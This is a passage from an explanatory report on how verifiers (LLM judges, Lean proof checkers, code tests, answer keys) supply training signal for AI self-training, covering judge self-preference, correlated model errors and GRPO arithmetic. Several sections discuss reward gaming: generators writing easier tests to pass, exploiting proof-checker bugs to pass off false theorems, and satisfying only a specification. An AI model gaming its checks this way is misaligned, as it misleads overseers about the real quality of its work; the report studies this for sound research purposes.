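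That second figure has two possible explanations. The model may favour the answer because it wrote it, or it may be unable to judge answers to a question it got wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge to choose again. On average, judges favoured the substitute almost as often, which accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments.

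The remaining 10.4% was unevenly distributed. Several large models still favoured their own wrong answers by a clear margin, including the largest Qwen2.5, though on the competition problems that result rests on only 20 questions. Chen and colleagues had found that longer reasoning before a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found the effect inconsistent with the control in place, and some Qwen models seemed to get worse.

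More recent judges also give mixed results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores showed that some of the ten models rated their own output higher than that of others, and some rated it lower. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, while a small Qwen3.6 model rated its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the experiment controlled for other differences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own answers to medical questions with the ranks other judges gave the same answers, and found self-preference in every judge. The size of the preference varied, and the result depended on the measure. For example, one judge scored its own answers lower than other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

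In self-training, the remedy for a judge's errors depends on their cause. If the judge favours text it wrote, another model of equal ability should do better, but if it can't tell right from wrong on a hard question, another model with the same limits will also fail. Some self-preference is harmless. The candidates in a self-training loop usually all come from the same generator, so a judge that adds one point to every answer in its own style doesn't change their order. The harm comes when the judge accepts the generator's wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

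Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined those wrong answers in *Verification Mirage*. Six models that can read images answered questions about medical scans, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each generator's mistakes were to miss. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A verifier that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

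Without that adjustment, missing a hard-to-spot mistake can look like favouritism. For example, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions, so at least part of the difficulty lay in the errors themselves. All three models were best at catching the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver.

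A transcript from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* gives an example of a model accepting the kind of error it makes itself. In an altered school problem, Sara earns nothing for the first four times she mows the lawn. During a self-check, the model copied this condition word for word, then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

### Models are making more similar mistakes

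Choosing a different model helps less if all models are becoming alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so plain agreement reveals little. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

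Observed agreement uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers, so two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the two being compared. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version scored with a key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

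Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another. In a separate experiment, a small model labelled data for a larger one to train on. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. After controlling for the difference in their accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35, so making different mistakes still helped, but much of the apparent benefit came from the difference in accuracy.

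Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the increase, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The cause is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in separate data, which suggests that a capable and independent verifier may become harder to find as models improve.

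### Two views of the same problem

An older theory explains what kind of independence two learners need. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify web pages with only a few labelled examples. Each page has two descriptions, or views, which are the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. Either view would be enough to classify the page if there were plenty of labels. So they trained one learner on each view, and used each learner's predictions on unlabelled pages as extra training data for the other. This significantly improved classification of real web pages.

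The theory assumes that the views are independent once the true category is known, so among pages of one category, the wording of the links gives no clue to the wording of the page. When the link learner mislabels some pages, its mistakes are therefore random with respect to the page wording within each category. With enough examples, the page learner can still find the right pattern. If both learners tend to fail on the same pages, the mistakes form a pattern of their own, and each learner learns it from the other's labels.

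Two language models that read the same problem share a single view of it, however different their weights are. Hiding the proposed answer from the checker doesn't add a second view. When Jin and colleagues asked models to solve the medical questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases.

They had more success by changing the question. When a model's second answer disagreed with one it had accepted, they reduced the disagreement to a small visual detail, such as which side of the scan shows a finding. The same model then reported that detail from the image, in a fresh context and without seeing either answer. Its report determined whether the original answer was kept. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. The check became somewhat more independent without any change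 to the model's weights, but about three-quarters of the wrong answers were still accepted.

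## Where can the ground truth come from?

Jin and colleagues made their check more independent by changing the question, but the same model still produced every answer from the same scan. A verifier can do better if some of its information comes from outside the models. The available sources range from proof checkers, which involve almost no model judgment, to votes among the model's own answers, which rely on it entirely.

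### Proof checkers

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. It usually has far too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software, most often Lean. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

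The verdict comes from Lean's kernel, a small trusted component that has to check every proof (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Unless the kernel has a bug, any proof it accepts shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version that looks right and compiles. It is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because the kernel would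 accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Formal code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

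Somebody therefore has to read the statement, and that can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and thought the best evidence that they were correct was that the theorem turned out to be provable. This is evidence because many mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that turned the statement into a different true theorem.

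### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines across 175,187 files, so nobody could have checked it by reading it.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge or Claude for the statement. It was written before there was an answer to fit it to.

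One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Volunteers had also written the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The match rules out the possibility that a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines had changed the theorem's meaning.

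Several kernels written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. An independent kernel called nanoda checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), written with three AI systems, is a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A generator whose reward comes only from the kernel is not rewarded for making its proofs easier to follow.

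### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the bug report.

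Despite this episode, other mistakes found in Lean's kernel suggest that a second checker would have stopped most attempts to pass off a false theorem, provided its users kept it up to date. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a specialised AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson's observation about real cases still stood.

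A more thorough remedy is a checker with its own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which can't accept a false theorem if the set theory behind its correctness proof is consistent. Faults in the compiler could still affect it, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language with a different compiler. The Riemann proof passed both versions.

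Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, so the same family of models produced both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This circularity is limited because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and other people's kernels also accepted the Riemann proof.

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of human work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Checking proofs is much faster than writing them, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But the size of proofs is becoming a problem. The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, and Xena reports that compiling it required a machine with 96 processor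 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Proof checking as a training signal

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, shows how a proof checker can be used to train a generator. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) began with about a million problems in ordinary language, far more than people had written in Lean. A language model translated them into about 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem.

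For each attempt, the system picks a statement and randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove it. A neural network suggests the next step, Lean carries it out if it is valid, and a search program explores the most promising paths. The system subtracts one point for each step, which favours short proofs. It then discards failed attempts and trains the network on the proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified.

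In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator's first attempt was faithful only 60% of the time, and only a third of the time in combinatorics. These errors mattered little for training. A mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and a verified proof of it is still correct, so the network can learn from it.

A translation needs to be faithful when someone wants the answer to a particular question. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of the five it attempted. Hubert and colleagues automated part of the check for faithfulness while training the translator. When an expert's translation of a problem existed, a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the machine's translation was equivalent to it. This check still requires a person to have written a correct translation first.

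AlphaProof's main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI chips), and translating the problems took another 100,000. The system's coverage depended on Mathlib, which lacked much of what Olympiad geometry requires, so a separate system handled the geometry problem.

### Running programs

Code can easily be checked from outside the model by running it. A test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) groups this with proof checking as a reward that doesn't depend on the model's internal state (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

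A test only covers the inputs it uses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program could start with zero and replace it whenever the list has a bigger number. It will pass any test whose list contains a positive number, but for the list −3, −1 it returns 0. Ordinary tests also won't reveal that a program is insecure or hard to maintain.

As with any verifier, even a low false positive rate can spoil the training set when the task is hard and most programs are wrong. Keeping some tests hidden, as in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, stops a generator from writing code that handles only the examples it has seen. But if the hidden tests have the same gaps as the visible ones, the faulty program for finding the largest number will pass both.

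Having the generator write the tests saves people time. But every expected output is a claim about the right answer, so the generator can make the same mistake in a test as in its program. Suppose the task is to count the days from March 1 to March 7, including both. The generator overlooks "including both" and writes a program that returns 6 instead of 7. If it then writes a test from the same misreading, the test also expects 6, and the program passes.

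When a model writes both a program and its tests, running the code shows only that they agree. The ground truth still comes from the model, even though the execution is external, so a model that misreads the question can write a wrong program that passes. A separate model writing the tests might avoid the mistake, or it might misread the question in the same way, as the correlated errors in the previous section suggest. If training also rewards a generator for passing its own tests, the generator can raise its reward by writing easier ones.

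Some tests avoid the problem because they don't need an expected output. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original, and a test can check both conditions for any input. Somebody still has to choose the right conditions, because a program that always returns an empty list would pass a test that checked only the order.

Another approach is to ask questions that can be answered by running a program. What a program prints for a given input is a fact about that program, no matter who wrote it. He et al. cite Absolute Zero, a system that creates reference solutions by running code, without any problems or solutions from people. The answers don't depend on the model's judgment, but running the code doesn't guarantee that the problems are worth solving.

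### Games and simulators

AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that inspired AlphaProof, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. The rules determine who won, and a computer can apply them with very little computation. Winning is the aim of a game, so the verifier measures almost exactly what the designers want.

Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics is harder than chess in one way, because it has no universal starting position. Self-play can begin every chess game from the same position and produce all the others, but a theorem prover needs many different problems to start from, which is why AlphaProof needed millions of them.

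Some mathematical tasks, like puzzles, have answers that a program can check. In the arithmetic game Countdown, a program can recompute the player's calculation and compare the result with the target. To check a formula for an integral, a program can compare numerical values at sampled points, as He and colleagues describe. This check occasionally passes a wrong formula that happens to be close enough at all the points.

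A simulator can check attempts at physical tasks, but only by what happens in the simulation. A robot that learns to walk in a simulator with too much friction may slip on a real floor.

### Reference answers

If a problem has a short, definite answer and somebody has already solved it, an answer key makes new answers easy to check. A matching answer can still come from faulty reasoning, as Zhang's experiment with GSM8K showed. The key may also be wrong, and the program that compares answers with the key may reject a correct answer written in a different form.

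*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that last problem occurs. A 7-billion-weight model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, and a widely used rule-based checker compared them with the answer key. The checker marked about 226,000 of the answers in the required format wrong. Two language models then reviewed these rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

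That is a share of the rejected answers only. Mistaken rejections make up less than 9% of all the model's answers. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these rejections by hand and agreed that all but one were mistaken, so the figure is unlikely to be much too high. It may be too low, because an answer counted as right only if both reviewers agreed that it was.

The most common cause of the mistakes was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as giving an interval where the key has an inequality.

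In a later experiment, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers that models wrote during training. These errors do the most damage on hard problems. If every answer to a problem gets a zero, reinforcement learning has nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. At one stage, the checker found no right answers for half of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%.

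Xu and colleagues therefore trained TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the answers the checker rejects. Adding it raised scores by up to 10%. It also makes the verifier a little less independent, since the verdict now depends partly on a model. But comparing an answer with a key is a much narrower task than judging the answer without one, so the model has fewer ways to go wrong.

### Experiments and real outcomes

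Ground truth can come from evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a laboratory measurement or whether a customer's payment cleared. Ding and Wang (2026) argue in *Grounded Scaling* that AI agents should learn from this kind of evidence, including whether a shipment arrived or a product met its specification. They consider commercial platforms an especially good source, but this view deserves some caution because they work for Alibaba, whose business is online trade.

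Real outcomes are a noisy measure of an agent's performance. In one example, an agent buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If the platform works correctly 90% of the time at each step, all six steps succeed only 53% of the time. An agent that makes no mistakes will therefore fail almost half the time, and a reward based on the final outcome would penalize it for those failures.

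A record that looks reliable can also be wrong. Ding and Wang distinguish consistency from correctness with the example of a system that returns the same wrong response every time. To find out whether a stock record is correct, someone has to compare it with what is on the shelf.

The biggest drawback of physical tests is often how long they take. A computer can check thousands of proofs while a chemist runs one reaction, and a training loop that depends on physical tests can't go faster than the slowest of them.

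### People and their writing

People can judge almost anything, including tone, usefulness and whether an answer addresses the question. But they are slow and expensive, and they miss subtle errors, especially in work near the limit of their expertise. They also disagree with each other, as they did on many items in Kohli's test.

Existing text is a cheaper source of human judgement. A model can read part of a document, predict what comes next, and earn a reward if the prediction is right. Several methods of this kind, described by He and colleagues, can draw on trillions of words the model didn't write.

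The check tests whether the model predicted the author's words, not whether the author was right. For example, a model must call Pluto a planet to match a 1990 encyclopaedia. A model may also lose the reward for a true and sensible continuation that the author didn't choose.

Other methods have the model reconstruct the original text. A model might translate a sentence into French, translate it back, and receive a reward if the result matches the original. This catches lost information, but a "translation" that left the sentence in English would also score well.

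### Rubrics, votes and confidence

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect. A language model usually applies it, which makes it possible to grade essays, advice and other work with no answer key. If an expert wrote the list, some of the standard comes from outside the model, but the model still judges whether the answer meets it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that different kinds of model made some of the same errors at this stage. An answer can also satisfy every item and still be poor, because no list covers everything that matters.

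A majority vote, which treats the model's most common answer as correct, uses even less outside information. Apart from computing time, it requires only answers that a program can compare, so it works better for numerical answers than for essays. Rewarding the model's own confidence, as in sharpening, removes the need for comparable answers. Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

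### Do outside checkers stay reliable as models improve?

He et al. argue that outside checkers have a lasting advantage over a model's own judgement. "A compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves", they write, and a proof checker doesn't hallucinate. They conclude that the reward won't get worse as models produce more sophisticated work.

This is true of a single answer. If a checker rejects a false proof today, it will reject the same proof from a more capable model. But a verifier's false positive rate also depends on which wrong answers the generator writes, and a more capable generator can write wrong answers that its predecessor could not. The Lean kernel's bugs existed for some time before AI models became good at finding them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being instructed to. The response in 2026 shows that developers can repair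 a proof checker quickly, but the checker's reliability that year depended on people making those repairs.

A more basic objection is that outside checkers test a specification, while people care about the intention behind it. A verified kernel won't help if the theorem is the wrong one, and running the tests a thousand times won't reveal a requirement that nobody included. As a generator gets better at satisfying the specification, it also has more chances to find answers that satisfy only the specification. (Learned verifiers have this problem too, along with loopholes of their own.)

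How much this matters depends on how hard the intention is to write down. The rules of chess capture the intention almost completely. Experts had to vet Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis carefully, but only once, and it can now be used to check any number of attempted proofs. The intention behind software is much harder to write down. Users often discover what they wanted only after seeing what they got, so a fixed set of tests is likely to miss some of it.

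The claim by He and colleagues is therefore strongest where a short specification covers everything people want. In other fields, the checker may be just as reliable while its results become a poorer guide to the quality of the work.

### Tasks with no cheap outside check

Many tasks have an outside check for only part of the work. A program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist, but not that the argument is sound. Lean can check every theorem in a new mathematical theory, but it can't determine whether the theory was worth developing. Hubert and colleagues call this kind of judgement taste and describe it as an open research question.

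For other tasks, the check exists but comes too late or costs too much. It can take years to learn whether a treatment extends life or a policy reduces crime. After trying one business plan, a company can't go back and try another under the same conditions. For an essay, a summary or a piece of personal advice, people may not agree on the correct verdict.

Developers train models more on tasks that are easy to check, and the benefits don't necessarily carry over to other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers were harder to check. Even the harder-to-check questions were mathematics problems with an answer key, which essays and business plans don't have.

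## How does a verifier's judgement train a generator?

A verifier's verdicts improve a generator only when a training method uses them to change the generator's weights. One method trains the generator to imitate the accepted answers and discards the rest. Reinforcement learning also trains the generator to make the rejected answers less likely. In a third method, the verifier explains in words what is wrong with an answer, and the generator uses the explanation to revise it.

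### Copying the accepted answers

An early version of filtering and imitating appeared in programs that play board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls it expert iteration. A neural network, the apprentice, picks moves quickly. A search program, the expert, uses the network's suggestions to look further ahead and find better moves. The network trains to imitate the expert, and the improved network then guides a stronger search. The gain in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the apprentice copies it. Song and colleagues' guarantee for language models depends on the same two things, with the verifier's filtering in place of the search.

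Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and used the new model to answer the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising, starting each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

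The outside information in this loop is the answer key, so the filter keeps some lucky guesses, as in Zhang's experiment. One of the tests, on common sense, had five options per question, so random guessing would be right a fifth of the time.

The loop also stalls, because a question that the model never gets right adds nothing to the training set. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each question it had failed, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had received no hint. This brings harder questions into the training set, though reasoning written backwards from a known answer may justify the answer more than it shows how to find it. With this change, GPT-J reached 72.5% accuracy on the common-sense test, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

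Easy questions tend to supply most of the answers that pass the filter, even when the model solves some of the hard ones. In an experiment in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), about a third of the training problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed.

Developers still use filtering and imitation, often between rounds of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a model that acts on what it sees. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each question, and a language model discarded those with poor reasoning. The developers trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining answers before a second stage of reinforcement learning. They did this because reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is an inefficient way to produce a lot of it.

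### Using the rejected answers too

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which training raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so wrong answers have no effect on training. If wrong answers had a negative reward instead, training would make them less likely.

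Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, trains a generator by comparing a group of its answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO is an actor-critic method whose critic is usually about as large as the generator. GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average reward, but it still needs a verifier to supply the rewards.

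The generator writes a group of answers to one question, the verifier scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training then makes every token (fragment of text) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much one update can change the model, and training often adds a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model.

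If the verifier accepts 2 of 8 answers, both right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted answer then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, so all three accepted answers get +1.29. The two right answers get less than before, and the wrong one, which would have got −0.58 if rejected, now gets a third of the total positive weight.

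If the verifier makes the opposite error and rejects a right answer, training discourages that answer. For example, if the verifier accepts only one of the two right answers, that one gets +2.65 and the other gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones.

The advantage depends only on the share of answers accepted, *p*. Under the formula in *Goldilocks RL* (2026), an accepted answer gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a rejected one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An accepted answer therefore has a larger effect on the generator when fewer answers are accepted. The generator learns nothing from a question if the verifier accepts all eight answers or rejects all eight, because every reward then equals the mean.

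Two well-known variants treat the standard deviation differently, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the important difference between the methods. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages in the first example would be +0.75 and −0.25. This removes the extra weight that GRPO gives to questions the generator almost always or almost never gets right. DAPO drops groups in which every answer has the same reward, so they take up no part of an update.

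None of this arithmetic can tell a right answer from one that the verifier wrongly accepts. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. When the errors are random, their average effect is simple. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that without the division by the standard deviation, they multiply the learning signal by

1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

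which is the same as TPR − FPR, the quantity that determined whether filtering helps at all. For the verifier in the first section's example, with rates of 20% and 10%, the signal is 70% as strong as it would be with perfect verdicts. At zero the generator learns nothing about correctness, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

A model can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a fifth of the signal. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of competition problems, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so the formula isn't reliable for every model. It also doesn't cover errors that a generator can learn to trigger, which do far more damage.

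### How much do the rejected answers add?

Chaudhry compared GRPO with filtering and imitation, using each to train the same small Qwen model with the same verifier. The model had to apply several operations to a range of whole numbers, such as removing some of the numbers and then adding up the rest, and a program computed the correct answers. On 100 problems of mixed difficulty, each method had 19,200 attempts to learn from. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for filtering and imitation but took the settings for GRPO from earlier work, so if GRPO did better, poor tuning of the other method is unlikely to be the reason.

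GRPO was 9.2 percentage points more accurate on new problems. Its lead was 8.4 points after training only on easy problems and 10.9 points after training on problems the model solved only some of the time. Most of GRPO's gain from this second set was on hard problems, where accuracy doubled from 29% to 58%. One round of filtering and imitation barely changed the untrained model's accuracy of 67.3%.

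Part of the difference comes from when the answers are sampled. GRPO samples from the current generator at each of its 300 steps, while simple filtering uses answers from the original model throughout. Chaudhry repeated the filtering three times with fresh answers, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining 7.7 could come from GRPO's use of rejected answers or from its much more frequent sampling, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

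Other results suggest that fresh sampling matters a lot. *DeepSeekMath* had already found that filtering the current model's answers worked much better than filtering the original model's, especially late in training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on accepted answers was competitive with GRPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to ignoring questions for which every answer was wrong, rather than to how it scales rewards. Rejected answers may therefore help less than Chaudhry's headline figures suggest.

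Chaudhry also checked that the verdicts themselves mattered. In single runs on the mixed problems, rewarding correct answers gave 78.7% accuracy. Rewarding any clearly stated answer gave 63.7%, and random rewards gave 47.7%, both worse than no training.

Even with good verdicts, GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98% at least once, and the GRPO versions solved about 96%. This resembles the sharpening that Huang and colleagues described, except that an outside program determines which answers become more likely.

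### Judging the steps

GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution has nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. If two mistakes cancel out and the final answer is correct, training reinforces both. A verifier that scores each step, usually called a process reward model, could in principle assign credit more precisely than one that scores only the outcome.

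In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using the school maths problems in GSM8K. Training on final answers gave an error rate of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from training on human-written solutions. The reasoning differed more. When the final answer was right, the best model trained only on final answers still made a mistake in its working 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with human judgements of each step. These estimates are rough, because the people marking the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both markers saw it, and 22.8% if one marker was enough.

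Uesato and colleagues also found that a learned verifier could recover some of the missing detail. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Using it as the reward cut mistakes in the working to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

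On harder competition problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on the same solutions and changed only the labels. Step labels produced better reward models than final-answer labels at every dataset size. This comparison somewhat favors step labels, because wrong reasoning reaches the right answer unusually often in this set of problems. But step labels also produced better reward models than whole-solution labels from a large model that could catch such cases.

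People had to mark the steps in the original data, which is too expensive for most other subjects. Researchers therefore replaced human marking with rollouts, in which a model continues from a given step several times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer, so a step scores 0.75 if six of eight do. This method needs only an answer key, but it measures whether a solution can still succeed, and a wrong step may score well because a capable model notices the error and repairs it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on different sources of labels on a test of finding errors in reasoning. Human labels gave the best results despite being the smallest dataset, a language model's judgements came second, and rollouts came last despite being the largest.

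Newer step verifiers often write an argument before giving a verdict. *StepWiser* (2025) trains such a judge on step labels derived from checked final answers. The PRIME method works out step rewards from final-answer labels and keeps updating its reward model on the generator's new answers, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

Step scores are difficult to turn into a training signal. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes for step rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores of its own step and all later ones. If three steps have standardised scores of +1, +1 and −1, their tokens get advantages of +1, 0 and −1. The second step was good, but it gets no credit because a bad one followed. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that summing these scores taught a model to write more thinking steps and fewer solution steps,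 and added checked final answers as a remedy.

Most reasoning work therefore uses step verdicts to supplement the main reward, which still comes from the final answer. In *VeriGate* (2026), for example, the outcome verifier controls when step scores count. The stated aim is to gain the detail of step scores while keeping an outcome reward that is harder to game.

### Criticism the generator can use

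A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, while written criticism can show where an argument fails and why. In a typical loop, the generator writes a solution, the verifier returns a verdict with comments, and the generator revises the solution until the verifier accepts it or the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) measured what a verifier's comments add to its verdicts. Both versions of the test used perfectly accurate verdicts, so only the comments differed. In one version, the generator was told only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. In the other, it also received comments from an untrained Qwen3-8B, which raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points by the last round.

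Revising one answer doesn't change the generator's weights, so the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. To make it last, a designer can reward the generator for revisions that turn out to be right, or for criticising its own work accurately. Both require a verifier whose criticism is worth following. Final-answer labels don't teach that very well, because a verifier can learn to predict that an answer is wrong without finding the mistake.

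### Grading proofs with no answer key

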